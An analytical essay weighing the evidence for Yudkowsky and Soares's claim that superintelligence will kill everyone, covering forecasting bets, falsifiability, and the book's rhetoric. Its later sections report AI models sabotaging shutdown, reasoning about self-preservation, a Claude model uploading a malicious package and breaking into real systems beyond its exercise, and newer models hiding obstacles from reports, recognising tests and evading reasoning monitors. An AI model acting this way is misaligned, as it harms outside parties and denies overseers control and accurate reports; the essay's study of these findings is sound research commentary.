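Yudkowsky doubted physicists' 1960s prediction of the Higgs boson, a particle that was part of their explanation of why other particles have mass. The LessWrong post *Eliezer apparently wrong about higgs boson* quotes his reason, which was that modern physics did not have "its act sufficiently together" to make such a prediction. He accepted a bet that strong evidence for the particle would not appear in the 2014 edition of a standard reference work, and lost.

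A commenter on that post thought the loss hardly counted, because physics was not Yudkowsky's speciality and he had bet at even odds. Betting at even odds does require little confidence. If he gave the particle a 40 percent chance and physicists gave it 80 percent, its discovery favours the physicists by only two to one. Christiano brings up the bet because it reflected a judgement about whether a scientific field could be trusted, and Yudkowsky's pessimism about AI depends partly on similar judgements about alignment researchers.

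The forecast about a small team is more relevant. Yudkowsky made it in *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013), a collection of his arguments with the economist Robin Hanson. He imagined programmers who combine published research with a few discoveries of their own, go "down into their basement", and produce an AI that can rewrite itself. He argued that the human genome fits into less than a gigabyte, that the brain "just doesn't look all that complicated" beside an operating system, and that a small difference in design separates humans from chimpanzees, who do no science.

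Garfinkel grants that a program of ten million lines, about the size of a genome, might be enough to specify a system as capable as a person, but training that system could still take enormous computing power. Hanson had argued in the debate that Yudkowsky underrated computing power and data, and AI since then has depended heavily on both. But Hanson made mistakes too, such as praising Cyc, a project that now looks like a dead end. Garfinkel thinks Yudkowsky was more reasonable than Hanson on some other questions.

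Garfinkel lists this forecast among his "somewhat disputable" examples because a small team could still make the decisive discovery. But Yudkowsky also expected AI to have little effect on the world before that discovery, and that was wrong. His error makes his present proposal more workable, because inspectors can count chips in a data centre but could never find every skilled programmer working at home.

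### The Mathematical Olympiad

Yudkowsky's clearest success came from a November 2021 argument with Christiano about the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), a contest of six very hard problems for school students. Christiano put the chance of an AI winning gold between 2022 and 2025 at 8 percent. Yudkowsky put it at 16 percent or more, which Christiano later treated as exactly 16 percent. AI models reached the gold-medal standard in July 2025, and Christiano confirmed the result, according to a comment under *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer*.

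Christiano had said in advance that this would earn Yudkowsky "1 bit of epistemic credit". One bit is evidence that doubles the odds in favour of one view over another, and here

0.16 ÷ 0.08 = 2

Someone who had trusted the two men equally on such questions would now favour Yudkowsky by two to one. If no AI had won gold, the ratio would have been 0.92 ÷ 0.84, or about 1.1 to one in Christiano's favour, roughly an eighth of a bit of evidence. Christiano added that neither of them had thought very carefully about the question, so it would be reasonable to change one's mind by less.

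Other people did better than both Yudkowsky and Christiano. One commenter guessed that most people working in deep learning would go higher than 16 percent. Another gave 30 percent and, when asked why, offered only an intuition that the task would be easier than most people thought. By the same arithmetic, that commenter beat Yudkowsky by almost as much as Yudkowsky beat Christiano. So the result counts in Yudkowsky's favour, but achieving it took no special insight into AI.

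Christiano also gave a 4 percent chance that an AI would solve the hardest problem at one of the four contests. The hardest is usually problem 6, which all the models that won gold in 2025 failed, according to *hurtling through 2026*, a post of AI forecasts on the EA Forum. Yudkowsky gave no probability for this, so the result can't help show which of them forecast better.

Before the 2025 contest, Christiano explained his low number in a comment on the prediction market *Will an AI get gold on any International Math Olympiad*. He had first said gold was well over five years away, and raised his estimate only after looking at real problems and medal thresholds. He thought people tend to overestimate the difficulty of tasks in their own field, and that wanting to stay consistent had kept his final figure too low. He also described public progress in AI mathematics over the previous four years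 as near the 90th percentile of what he had expected.

He never thought the bet tested much. He and Yudkowsky were optimistic about similar methods for proving theorems, and so few people had worked on the problem that there was almost no trend to extrapolate. An early win would raise his estimate that AI would transform the world by 2040 from 25 percent to about 40 percent. That change concerns how fast AI will progress and not what goals it will have, since an AI that is good at mathematics could have almost any goals.

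Yudkowsky and Christiano had looked for better bets. Yudkowsky named events he thought more likely on Christiano's view than on his own, such as the world economy doubling in a four-year period before the world ends, or someone spending $10 trillion to train one AI. Christiano was willing to bet on fast growth, but Yudkowsky could hardly win such a bet until shortly before the end of the world, when he would have little use for the money.

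### The complaint about selection

Garfinkel called his own examples "cherry-picked" and said that a fuller review would surely make Yudkowsky look better. He had not properly read some of the documents he summarised, and thought there was roughly a 50 percent chance he would later want to correct something. He considered the selection fair because Yudkowsky often draws attention to his successes and many readers already respect him greatly.

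A list of failures can show that a record is mixed but not how mixed, because someone with five failures in ten forecasts could have the same list as someone with five in five hundred. Two of Garfinkel's examples are criticisms of Yudkowsky's reasoning rather than failed forecasts. In one, he says that Yudkowsky's arguments in the early 2010s had too many gaps to support the roughly 50 percent chance of doom that Yudkowsky recalls giving at the time. In the other, he says that Yudkowsky relied too much on a theorem about rational choice, which shows that an agent whose preferences are consistent in certain ways will act as if it were maximising some score. Critics replied that this implies little about how real AIs will behave. A reader who sides with Yudkowsky won't count either example as a mistake, so the two examples provide no independent evidence about his judgement.

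One commenter objected more fundamentally that most researchers have no embarrassing forecasts because they never made large claims, and that in a new field "a mixed track record is the price of entry". Many people who once dismissed the danger of AI had moved towards Yudkowsky's view, which the commenter considered better evidence than anything on Garfinkel's list. Garfinkel agreed that Yudkowsky is unusually innovative, but thought this was a separate question from whether the risk is 5 percent or 99 percent. He is right to separate them, because the first person to notice a danger can still misjudge its size.

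The same commenter later told another one that they both considered Yudkowsky "systematically overconfident", and proposed correcting for it instead of ignoring him. Suppose Yudkowsky is 90 percent sure of the main claims behind his research and everybody else gives them 10 percent. The commenter would halve Yudkowsky's figure and then give it 30 percent of the weight:

0.3 × 45 + 0.7 × 10 ≈ 20 percent

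This is twice the estimate of a reader who ignores Yudkowsky, but far below Yudkowsky's own. His defender therefore gives a good reason to take his ideas seriously, but doesn't justify his level of confidence.

The other commenter had pointed out that the difference can matter enormously in practice. If AI has a 99.99 percent chance of killing everyone, preventing a deadly pandemic will save humanity's future in only one case out of 10,000, because AI destroys it in the rest. If the chance is 50 percent, the same work will save that future in half of cases. Garfinkel later wrote that in a second version he would either drop his overall claim about how far to trust Yudkowsky or defend it more explicitly.

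### How little a short record can settle

A few forecasts can expose overconfidence much more easily than they can justify near-certainty. If someone makes ten independent forecasts at 99 percent and that confidence is justified, the chance of two or more failures is only about 0.4 percent, so two failures would be strong evidence that the confidence was too high. But someone who is right only 90 percent of the time has about a 35 percent chance (0.9¹⁰) of getting all ten right. It would take hundreds of forecasts to show that someone's 99 percent confidence is justified.

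Even the easier test can't be applied to Yudkowsky's record. He attached no odds to three of the six forecasts in the table, and he didn't claim 99 percent confidence in any of the five that have a result so far. Gwern and colleagues' registry listed four of his bets when it was last updated, in May 2022. Only two had been decided, the one about the Higgs boson and one about whether his Harry Potter fan fiction would win a Hugo Award, and one of the other two runs until 2112.

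Even a bet with stated odds can be hard to settle if the two sides have different deadlines in mind. Yudkowsky had spoken of AI having the ability by the end of 2025, while Christiano meant an AI built before that summer's contest. Christiano said he would have given odds of 10 percent instead of 8 if AI could attempt the 2025 problems until the end of the year.

Hindsight also makes old forecasts look worse than they were. In the *Plan*, Yudkowsky says that Eric Drexler, the best-known advocate of nanotechnology, predicted it for 2015. Yudkowsky's own midpoint was 2012, so he mostly shared the timing error of an expert he trusted. Many AI researchers also shared his doubts about neural networks. These mistakes are evidence that he can be as wrong as his contemporaries, which matters when he asks people to believe him over nearly all of them.

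His failed forecasts err in different directions. He expected nanotechnology and AI far too early, but he was too sceptical of the methods that eventually worked. These errors therefore don't show whether he overestimates or underestimates how hard alignment is.

Only the 2008 bet is about what a superintelligence would do. A LessWrong user paid Yudkowsky $10, and Yudkowsky owes $1,000, adjusted for inflation, if somebody builds a superintelligence "without paying any attention to Friendliness" (his early word for alignment) and the world doesn't end. Ignoring interest, he comes out ahead on average if the chance of having to pay is below 1 percent. But AI companies now do at least some work on alignment, so he might not owe the money even if a superintelligence left everyone alive.

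## Ask what observation would count against the claim

Evidence from a superintelligence's behavior would come too late to help anyone decide whether to build one, so people who want to check the book's thesis need a test they can apply earlier. In *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, Barnett and colleagues argue that Yudkowsky and Soares have not given them one. The halt to AI development that Yudkowsky and Soares advocate would hurt the critics' company, Mechanize, but readers can check the criticism against the texts for themselves.

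### The charge from Mechanize

They ask for a theory of AI training that has passed tests on systems people can study now. They agree that it would be unreasonable to demand to see an unfriendly superintelligence. But if the theory makes predictions only about future superintelligent AIs, they write, "then it is functionally unfalsifiable". They found "effectively zero empirical research" in the book's chapter on what training produces, which includes a dialogue of about 800 words between two aliens watching the Earth and over 1,400 words about an invented company and its AI, Mink.

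Barnett and colleagues add that Yudkowsky and Soares tend to explain evidence after it arrives. The pair wrote about alignment long before language models existed, and they did not predict such models or that AIs with today's command of language would be easy to make friendly. When these AIs appeared, Yudkowsky and Soares said their theories had been compatible with them all along. Barnett and colleagues don't try to settle whether the pair reinterpreted their old claims or had always kept them vague, because either way no observation could prove the theory wrong.

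Barnett and colleagues conclude that the book is closer to theology than to science, since it reasons at length about all-powerful beings that nobody has observed. That comparison is unfair as it stands, because physicists also reasoned about the Higgs boson for decades before anyone detected one. But the physicists could say what a detector ought to show, and the critics are entitled to ask for a similar prediction about superintelligent AI.

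Collier calls the thesis "selectively permeable to evidence". She points out that Yudkowsky had already concluded in 2006 that AIs would have uncontrollable alien values, when he assumed that programmers would write AIs by hand. The book reaches the same conclusion from the fact that companies grow AIs by training. She thinks that a theory can't depend much on facts about the technology if it survives such a complete change in it.

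Between them, these critics say that nobody could survive to observe the predicted event, that the theory gives no forecasts of its own about what happens before then, and that its proponents can interpret both good and bad AI behaviour as consistent with it.

### An outcome nobody could record

People who survived a superintelligence could record that the book was wrong, but if everyone died, nobody would be left to see that a forecast of safety was wrong. So if the complaint is only that the dead can't record results, it applies more to forecasts of safety than to forecasts of doom.

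A person who expects disaster and a person who expects safety may expect to see much the same things until it is too late to act. An observation that is equally likely on both views favours neither, so each person should keep the credence they started with. Someone who based their initial estimate on the safety record of cars and aeroplanes will stay calm, while someone who based it on what humans did to less intelligent animals will stay worried. Neither can call the other's view false because it is hard to test, since their own view is hard to test too.

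Yudkowsky and Soares give their own answer in the book's introduction, comparing their forecast to the prediction that an ice cube dropped into hot water will melt. Everybody knows that it will, even though nobody can work out where each molecule will be ten minutes later. Quirk, in *Is It Cringe To Believe AI Will Kill Us All?*, praises the passage and quotes its claim that in such cases "we know where almost all paths lead".

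An end can be easier to predict than the route to it. A forecaster in London may not know whether it will rain in ten days, but can be sure that next July will be warmer than next January. But someone who understands why ice melts can also predict much of what happens while it melts. Suppose a 20-gram ice cube at 0 °C goes into 200 grams of water at 80 °C. Ignoring heat lost to the glass and the air, the water should be at about 72 °C when half the ice has melted, and at about 65 °C when all of it has. If the water were still at 80 °C at the halfway point, something would be wrong with the theory. Similarly, an astronomer who expects an asteroid to hit the Earth can say where telescopes will see it next week.

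People are also confident that ice will melt because they have seen it happen many times. Nobody has observed a superintelligence, so Yudkowsky and Soares have to rely entirely on their theory. Observations made before the final outcome therefore matter more for their claim than for a prediction about ice. Their story of Sable can't supply any. They write in *Resources for Part II*, a supplement to the book, that the story "isn't a prediction", so it doesn't count against them if its events never happen.

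### Forecasts made before the end

An early forecast helps test a theory only if the event is more likely on that theory than on its rivals. AIs now cheat, which fits Yudkowsky and Soares's expectation that training would reward the wrong thing. But a commenter on Barnett and colleagues' essay points out that researchers knew about this problem well before MIRI existed. In a paper from 1998, an AI learned to ride a simulated bicycle towards a target. Its designers rewarded it for approaching but forgot to penalise it for going away, so it rode in circles. A Lego robot described in 2004 was supposed to follow a track, but earned its reward by going forwards and backwards along one straight section.

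Such examples still support the view that training misses its target, but they don't show that Yudkowsky and Soares have special insight, because anyone who had read about the bicycle example would also have expected cheating.

Item 12 of the 2022 list, *AGI Ruin*, comes closer to offering a test. Yudkowsky writes there that problems at high levels of intelligence may not show up at lower ones, or "may recur after being suppressed by a first patch". Researchers could check the second part by repairing a fault in one model and looking for it in a much stronger model trained in the same way. If repairs usually held, the claim would look weaker, but it wouldn't be refuted, because Yudkowsky wrote only that problems "may" recur. A numerical prediction, such as "half of all repairs will fail within two generations", could have been proved wrong.

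Critics have most reason to dislike item 13, because if many problems will not appear by themselves until AIs are dangerous, a quiet period proves little. But Yudkowsky also describes how people might get evidence sooner. They would have to predict which problems are coming, deliberately cause them in a laboratory, and find solutions that still work on the real problems. He doubts that people can do all of this, and in item 14 he adds that some problems may first appear only when an AI really could kill and replace its programmers. Even so, the Anthropic researchers who taught a model to cheat and then tried two remedies were following the procedure in item 13. The results of such experiments can count for or against his view.

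A more specific forecast comes from Arbital, an online encyclopedia. Yudkowsky wrote most of its pages on AI. According to one article, an AI that understands that it is an AI, running on a computer and surrounded by programmers, will by default reason that it doesn't want the programmers to shut it down and will look for ways to stop them. Current models understand all of this, so if the forecast is right, they should already behave this way by default.

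Palisade Research reported that, in an experiment, AI models sabotaged a mechanism for shutting them down. The interpretability researcher Neel Nanda and a colleague then read a model's reasoning and found a mundane explanation, which was that it had been told to do ten maths problems and couldn't do them if it was off. At times its reasoning also raised the possibility that the shutdown script was the real puzzle. When Nanda and his colleague told the model that allowing the shutdown mattered more than finishing, it stopped resisting, even when they said they would delete it afterwards and replace it with a better one. A member of Palisade replied that in its own tests some models had resisted despite explicit instructions to allow the shutdown, and that moving those instructions to the part of the prompt reserved for developers made resistance more common.

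The model reasoned that it couldn't finish its task if it was shut off, as Yudkowsky had described, though nobody had trained it to fear shutdown. But he also expected that getting an AI to accept correction would be very hard, and a sentence or two was often enough to do it. For models of this strength, his forecast about motives was partly right, but his forecast about correction was poor.

### Good behaviour, bad behaviour and what each is worth

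Millions of people talk to AIs every day, and Barnett and colleagues note that hardly anyone catches one plotting to kill everybody, though they say the book's theory "would most naturally predict" such plotting. This is a real attempt at falsification, but it tests a prediction Yudkowsky and Soares did not make. S.K., a LessWrong user who annotated the essay, answers that no existing AI could survive without people or take over, so none would gain by trying. Yudkowsky makes a stronger claim in the 2025 edition of *AGI Ruin*, where he expects an AI with the wrong goals to "give no sign of value misalignment until they've achieved near-certainty of victory".

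That sounds like a theory that nothing could refute, since it turns good behaviour into what a dangerous AI would show us. Whether it is depends on the probabilities. Suppose somebody gives the book's account of AI motives a 50 percent chance. They think researchers would by now have caught an AI plotting with a probability of 5 percent if the account is right, and 0.1 percent if it is wrong. Catching one would raise their credence to

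0.05 ÷ (0.05 + 0.001) ≈ 98 percent

while catching none would lower it to

0.95 ÷ (0.95 + 0.999) ≈ 49 percent

So it is legitimate to treat bad behaviour as strong evidence and good behaviour as weak evidence, as long as bad behaviour is rare on either view and good behaviour is at least some evidence against the claim. The small reductions in credence should also add up. Ten successive generations of AI with the same clean result would bring it down to about 38 percent if each result were independent. The results wouldn't be independent if the AIs were all behaving well because none could yet win, and in that case the theory becomes hard to test.

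Yudkowsky and Soares list six kinds of AI misconduct in a supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They say there that good behaviour is "not in tension" with strange underlying drives, but they do not claim that it supports their case. They call language models "noisy sources of evidence" and advise people to look at how AIs behave in strange, high-pressure situations. They also say that Claude appears so often in their laboratory examples because Anthropic is the only company that sets up the relevant tests. If so, another company's models may have a clean record only because nobody ran those tests on them.

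They make too much of the bad behaviour. Their six cases count heavily against the theory that "it's easy to make AIs nice", but critics such as Christiano and MacAskill hold the more moderate view that training often goes wrong and developers can often repair the damage. With millions of users, some AI was bound to flatter, cheat or rant. If a list of such cases was 90 percent likely on the moderate view and 99 percent likely on the book's view, it would favour the book's view by only 1.1 to one.

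S.K. offers a better example of an alien drive. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, developed a persona obsessed with spirals, which got users to post messages about it on Reddit, and some Claude models show a similar fascination. Neither commercial pressure nor any human motive obviously explains this. S.K. also argues that Grok's "MechaHitler" episode matters more than it seems. Barnett and colleagues dismiss strange responses to jailbreaks because they see no reason why anyone would choose a superintelligence's inputs to trip it up. But by S.K.'s account, nobody was trying to trip Grok up; an employee had only instructed it not to avoid politically incorrect claims if they were well supported.

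S.K. then mentions a finding that helps the other side. An investigation of which models feed users' delusions found that Kimi K2, a Chinese model, did so least in August 2025. Its makers had trained it on tasks with checkable answers and on criticising its own work, not on pleasing people. We would expect this result if training has fairly predictable effects. Yudkowsky and Soares call an advanced AI's preferences "practically impossible to predict". One trait in one model can't refute that, but a long run of such results would.

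Critics also make their view immune to evidence if they reject every laboratory demonstration of dangerous behaviour as unrealistic and treat the absence of disasters in ordinary use as proof of safety. Another commenter on Barnett and colleagues' essay complains that when researchers do produce such behaviour in an experiment, people dismiss the set-up as artificial.

Collier's complaint is the hardest to answer, because it follows from arithmetic. Suppose someone in 2006 puts the chance of disaster at 90 percent and thinks developers are equally likely to grow AIs or to craft them by hand. If learning that AIs are grown would raise the figure to 95 percent, learning that they are crafted must lower it to 85. Someone who would have been equally certain either way can't cite the fact that AIs are grown as a reason for alarm. Yudkowsky could coherently reply that grown and crafted AIs would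 both be lethal, for different reasons. But then the book's chapter on how companies grow AIs describes how he expects the disaster to happen, and gives no reason to be surer of it than he was in 2006.

She also objects that Yudkowsky and Soares use today's AI to show that superintelligence is coming, then deny that today's AI can teach us about it. This objection is less damaging, because today's AI can be better evidence of what a superintelligence could do than of what it would want. Companies measure their models' abilities directly, but a model's friendliness is hard to separate from its training to seem friendly.

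### Testing the premises

Engineers estimate how likely a new reactor is to melt down by testing its pumps and valves, without causing a meltdown. People can test a claim about superintelligence in a similar way by breaking it into parts. Transformer's reviewer treats the book's argument as a series of steps, starting with an AI developing preferences, and holds that the argument fails if any step is wrong.

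The reviewer thought the first step of the argument failed. In the book, Yudkowsky and Soares describe an AI that learns to drive a taxi in any city by building its own map and planning routes, and they infer that an AI with such general skill would also have something like wants. The reviewer objected that the AI would find a way round a closed road for the same reason a chess program defends its queen. In the reviewer's view, both produce certain outputs from certain inputs, and neither has to want anything that it would protect against its makers.

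The reviewer later republished the piece in the newsletter Changing Lanes with a note reporting a partial change of mind. The note discusses an experiment in which Anthropic asked models to grade transcripts and told them that a negative grade would lead to punishment for the transcript's author. The models gave positive grades about 74 percent of the time. Anthropic then gave them the same transcripts, with no memory of the earlier exercise, and said that a positive grade would lead to punishment. Positive grades fell to 3 percent. Only the consequences had changed, so the reviewer concluded that the models were acting on what they expected to happen next. The reviewer calls this "a gesture toward" a goal, not yet a goal.

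This is a good example of how to test the argument, because a critic had named the premise that seemed weakest and an experiment produced evidence about it. If the models had given the same grades both times, the premise would have looked even weaker. Instead, the result makes it more likely that AIs will have preferences. It gives less support to the argument's next claim, that these preferences will conflict with human values. Wanting to spare somebody punishment is a familiar and rather decent motive, even though it made the models useless as graders, so the result makes it slightly less likely that AIs' preferences will be alien.

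Some defenders of the claim think it is wrong to ask for experiments. A commenter on Barnett and colleagues' essay argues that a person who can think of a deceptive strategy has reason to fear that a superhuman AI will use it, even if no current model can. If a future system logically implies a risk, the commenter writes, it is "silly" to reply that there is no empirical evidence. Such reasoning can show that a danger is possible but not that it is 99 percent likely, because the conclusion is no more certain than the premises, and premises about what training produces need empirical evidence.

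S.K. also tries to shift the burden of proof. S.K. says a critic can reject the book's argument only by believing that vastly powerful AIs are impossible, that people can easily align them by testing weaker ones, or that alignment easily carries over from weak AIs to strong ones. Someone would need to believe roughly this to be sure of survival, but a critic can doubt that everyone will die just by giving one of these possibilities a reasonable chance, without believing that alignment is easy.

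### Observations that should change a reader's mind

In their supplement on AI misconduct, Yudkowsky and Soares say where people should look for evidence but not which findings would be reassuring. The premises of their argument suggest some possibilities.

| What to observe | Should lower confidence in the book | Should raise it |
|---|---|---|
| Repairs | A fix made in one model still works in much stronger ones | The fault returns as models improve, or moves to places the fix didn't cover |
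| Recognised tests | Models behave equally well whether or not they think somebody is testing them | They behave worse when they think nobody is |
| Prediction | Developers can say before training what a model will be inclined to do | Serious faults keep surprising the people who tested for them |
| Chances to gain power | Models with a real opportunity turn it down | They take it, for purposes beyond the task |
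| Correction | Models accept shutdown even when it costs them their task | They resist despite clear instructions, and do so more as they improve |
| Hidden motives | Investigators reliably find motives that colleagues have planted in a model | A model conceals its motives from them |

No single result would settle the matter, and someone could still argue that a superintelligence will differ from every earlier system. But if most of the middle column came true over several generations of AI systems, anyone who remained just as sure of disaster would deserve Barnett and colleagues' criticism.

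### Four break-ins by Claude models

Recent evidence gives both columns some support. In *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026), Anthropic examined four incidents in which Claude models broke into real companies' systems. The models were doing security exercises that required them to find secret data on a target machine. Their instructions said they had no internet access, but a configuration error gave them access.

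In the worst case, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, the public library from which most Python programmers install software. Fifteen systems installed the package, and the model used a password leaked from one of them to enter a real security firm's database. In July Anthropic had explained the incidents it then knew of as operational failures, because the models kept writing in their reasoning that they were in a simulation, but it has since withdrawn that explanation. Fresh copies of Mythos 5, shown the same evidence piece by piece, were much more likely to recognise that a system was real. When researchers edited the record to make this clearer, the model acknowledged more risk of harm but mostly continued the attack. It stopped only when they made the evidence unmistakable. Anthropic calls the two faults biased reasoning and recklessness.

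Two months later, OpenAI's "Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol" (November 2026) reported that these models scored about the same as their predecessor on most alignment tests and took fewer improper actions in simulated office work. In two tests they more often failed to mention obstacles that had blocked their work, such as a missing file, though extra instructions reduced this substantially. Mowshowitz's "GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol: The System Card" (November 2026) quotes further findings that the Astra model showed more signs of detecting when it was being tested and, in some tests, was better at evading monitors that read its reasoning.

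People who accept the book's argument and people who doubt it can both find support in these facts.

| Finding | How a believer could read it | How a doubter could read it |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 went on attacking despite signs that its targets were real | Training for success produced a drive to succeed that outweighed harm to strangers | It stopped once the evidence was unmistakable |
| Anthropic found no goals beyond the exercise, no concealment and no cooperation between AIs | None of these would have helped an AI at this level | The step from odd behaviour to alien purposes still lacks evidence |
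| In a re-creation of the exercise, Mythos 5 did severe harm about 80 percent of the time and two newer models about 30 percent | The newer models may have recognised the test | Developers are reducing a fault they know about |
| GPT-6.2 took fewer improper actions and more often noticed tests | It has learned when to behave | It has learned to behave |

On some points one reading is clearly better. Anthropic's checks before release did not warn it of anything this severe, which belongs in the right-hand column of the list under prediction. One of its new monitors would also have missed the Mythos 5 incident, because the model's written reasoning led the monitor to treat the targets as simulated. On the other hand, the absence of any purpose beyond the exercise counts as evidence, because the models had opportunities to do something for themselves. Each run lasted between 10 and 34 hours,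 and the models had stolen passwords and open access to the internet. Anthropic also searched about 481 million other records and found no incident as bad or worse.

The incidents therefore fit one of the book's predictions much better than another. Yudkowsky and Soares predicted that training AIs to succeed would make them persist past obstacles their makers meant to be final, and Mythos 5 did. They also predicted that AIs would have strange goals, but an AI that does anything to win a contest it was told to win is pursuing an ordinary goal with too few scruples.

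The fall from 80 to 30 percent is hard to interpret because the newer models did harm only after stating, correctly in this case, that their surroundings were simulated. The 30 percent may overstate the danger if the models would have held back in a real system, or understate it if they claim to be in a simulation whenever that is convenient, as Mythos 5 apparently did. Anthropic is cautious about applying the figure to the real world.

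Researchers could separate these readings before superintelligence exists by comparing, across model generations, how a model behaves when it recognises that it is being tested and when it doesn't. It would help if each side gave odds in advance. Suppose believers gave a 70 percent chance that the gap between the two behaviours would widen in the next model, and doubters gave 30 percent. One result would shift the odds between the two views by a factor of 7/3. Five independent results in the same direction, at the same odds, would shift them by a factor of about 69.

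## Judge the title, the tone and the stories

Most people will judge the book long before anyone runs such experiments, and many will judge it by the title or a story they remember. Critics who accuse Yudkowsky and Soares of rhetorical excess complain about the certainty of the title, stories used in place of arguments, contempt for other researchers, and an alarming tone.

Kelsey Piper would put most of this aside. She writes in The Argument's *If someone builds it, will everyone die?* that when authors say we are all about to die, "the only question that matters" is whether they are right. She has a point, since a badly written warning can still be true. Kendiukhov (2025) goes further in *The statement "IABIED" is true*, holding that the book's title is true even if most of the book is false. But readers who can't settle the question themselves depend on how the authors present it, so they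 need to know where the presentation is more persuasive than the reasons.

One way to find out is to restate the passage without the device. If the reason is now weaker, the original was more persuasive than it should have been; if it is unchanged, the device only made it easier to remember or more irritating to read. MIRI has made the comparison easier by publishing a plain version of its case, *The Problem* (Bensinger, tanagrabeast and colleagues, 2025). *The Problem* has six authors, including Yudkowsky and Soares, but they wrote it independently of the book.

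### The title

Jeremy Williams, who reviews books on his blog, The Earthbound Report, calls the title "hyperbolic". The Spectator's much more hostile review, *The end is nigh*, describes it as "neither hyperbole nor metaphor", because the authors mean it. The evidence favours The Spectator. Gioino (2026), in *Ex–Google engineer Nate Soares hasn't added to his 401(k) in a decade*, reports that Soares stopped paying into his retirement account because he expects AI to kill everyone. That decision is more convincing evidence of his sincerity than anything he could write. He thinks humanity more likely than not has less than ten years left.

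Raymond Arnold (2025) gives the fullest defence of the title in *The title is reasonable*. He thinks people should say what they believe, and that Yudkowsky and Soares plainly believe the title. He also denies that they made obvious mistakes in reaching their view. But he himself puts the chance that everyone would die if somebody built a superintelligence at only about 60 percent, and the chance of an irreversible catastrophe at 80 percent.

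Neel Nanda, commenting on Arnold's post, agrees that the authors committed no "great epistemic sin" and acted reasonably given their beliefs. But he thinks they are far too confident, and that thoughtful readers will reject the message because near-certainty is so hard to defend. He would have found it much easier to support a claim that the risk is above 20 percent.

Yudkowsky and Soares explain in their online supplement that the title "isn't intended to communicate complete certitude". They compare it to shouting "Don't drink that! You'll die!" at a friend who is lifting a vial of poison. Nobody expects such a warning to include a survival rate. But we would shout the same words if the poison killed one drinker in three, so readers can learn very little about the probability from a title that works the same way.

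The comparison also doesn't fit the book's full thesis, which is carefully worded and has several conditions but still concludes, without a "probably", that everyone on Earth will die. In *The Problem*, Bensinger and colleagues write instead that "the expected outcome is human extinction", which is hardly less urgent but leaves room for other outcomes. The book's wording is more certain, and that extra certainty needs the reasons that earlier critics found missing.

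At least one professional reader took the stronger version literally. In *Maschine gegen Mensch*, Linß (2026) told readers of a German news agency that, if one believes the authors, a hostile takeover by a superintelligence will happen "mit Sicherheit" (with certainty). The comparison with poison might have prevented this reading, but the authors put it in an online supplement.

The title is also broader than the thesis because it doesn't limit the claim to present methods. Taken literally, it covers a superintelligence built with the help of Yudkowsky's textbook from the future, which he thinks could be safe. Titles have to be short, so this matters little by itself, but it becomes a problem when defenders use the thesis's narrower scope to deflect criticism. Arnold argues that many people who reject the title merely expect better methods and so don't disagree with the thesis. Ryan Greenblatt,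 another AI safety researcher, calls this a motte and bailey, which means advancing a bold claim and retreating to a safer one under attack. He thinks the authors clearly mean that everyone will die on the present course unless there is a miracle or a long pause. Arnold conceded that his phrasing had been "kinda motte-and-bailey-ish".

Arnold also considered "If anyone builds it, everyone loses" as a title that more worried researchers could have supported. He didn't think it quite worked, but it would have covered outcomes in which AI takes control and leaves some people alive.

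### Gods, whales and a chatbot called Mink

Yudkowsky and Soares open many chapters with parables, hoping to make some points simpler. John Pressman, who accepts most of the book's individual statements but not its thesis, objects that a real and urgent threat "does not begin with Once Upon a Time". Mowshowitz, who quotes him, treats this as a matter of style and reports that MacAskill considers the parables a distraction. In the magazine Cosmonaut, *A Thesis on the History of the 21st Century* (2026) accuses Yudkowsky and Soares of using "childish science-fiction parallels" to show off their intelligence.

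Readers disagree about the quality of the writing, and their opinions have little to do with whether they accept the argument. Timothy Lee, a sceptic, found the book surprisingly well written and liked the first few chapters best, while Piper, who accepts about half of the argument, thought the first half was weaker. Transformer's reviewer hated the prose but thought the parables were often effective.

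Pressman's rule would exclude some good explanations. Piper explains why people could not outwit a superintelligence by comparing them to young children who try to deceive their parents but don't know which clues will give them away, such as superglue all over a five-year-old's hands. She says she prefers this to the authors' comparisons with armies and animals. Her story uses ordinary family life to explain something nobody has seen, and it makes the point well.

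Alexander quotes one of the book's parables at length. It is set two million years ago, during a game in which each god sponsors a kind of creature. The hominid-god announces that it has nearly won. The scorpion-god points out that hominids have no claws, armour or poison, and the redwood-god can't see which part of a hominid's body will produce the rocket fuel needed to reach the Moon.

Without the gods, the argument is that human bodies can't make rocket fuel, but humans used their brains to find a way to get it. Anyone who judged our ancestors by their bodies would have badly underestimated them, which is a good reason to distrust the claim that an AI without hands must be harmless. The argument holds up without the story, but the parable gets part of its force from hindsight, because everybody knows that the hominid-god wins and so the gods who doubt it look foolish. At the time, the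 bacteria-god was right that brains had not been much of an advantage so far, and the whale-god's creatures had larger brains and never built anything.

Bensinger and colleagues use the board game Go to argue for the same step. In about a year, AI went from never having beaten even the weakest professionals in a match to never losing a match to the best. This is better evidence because it concerns machines and anyone can check it, although Go, unlike the world, has fixed rules.

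The stories about Mink, an invented chatbot trained to keep users engaged, do less well. In the simplest version, it becomes superintelligent, puts people in cages and makes them chat with constant delight. In other versions, it prefers artificial partners, meaningless strings of text or angry conversations. According to Alexander, the authors call the first version a toy example and don't expect things to be that simple.

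Removing Mink leaves the evolution analogy and the claim that an AI's wants could differ from the intended ones in many ways. The four endings help to explain that claim, but they don't make any of the outcomes more probable. A reader may wrongly feel that they have seen four real cases of a training failure.

The stories also take up space that the argument needed. Piper says the authors rely throughout on two premises they barely defend: that nobody can soon build a superintelligence that answers questions honestly and has no long-term goals of its own, and that it makes no sense to wait for further warning signs. She found it exasperating to reconstruct half the argument herself and search the online notes for a missing step. Transformer's reviewer complains that the authors spend five pages on nuclear reactors and Chernobyl but don't properly explain technical terms they use. A commenter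 under that review replied that nobody can cover everything in 233 pages and that the supplements go into more detail. That excuses some omissions, but not the failure to defend premises the conclusion depends on.

### Sable's extra computing power

Alexander's more specific complaint about Sable is that the company in the story has invented a "parallel scaling technique", which makes an AI much smarter when it runs on more chips at once. He says he is no expert, but he doubts that anything like it exists. The technique allows a single AI to turn dangerous during one test, as he thinks Yudkowsky and Soares expect, whereas more moderate researchers expect many competing AIs to improve over several years. He argues that Yudkowsky and Soares should have defended the technique if they think it is likely, and that otherwise they seem to have included it "to rig the game in their favor".

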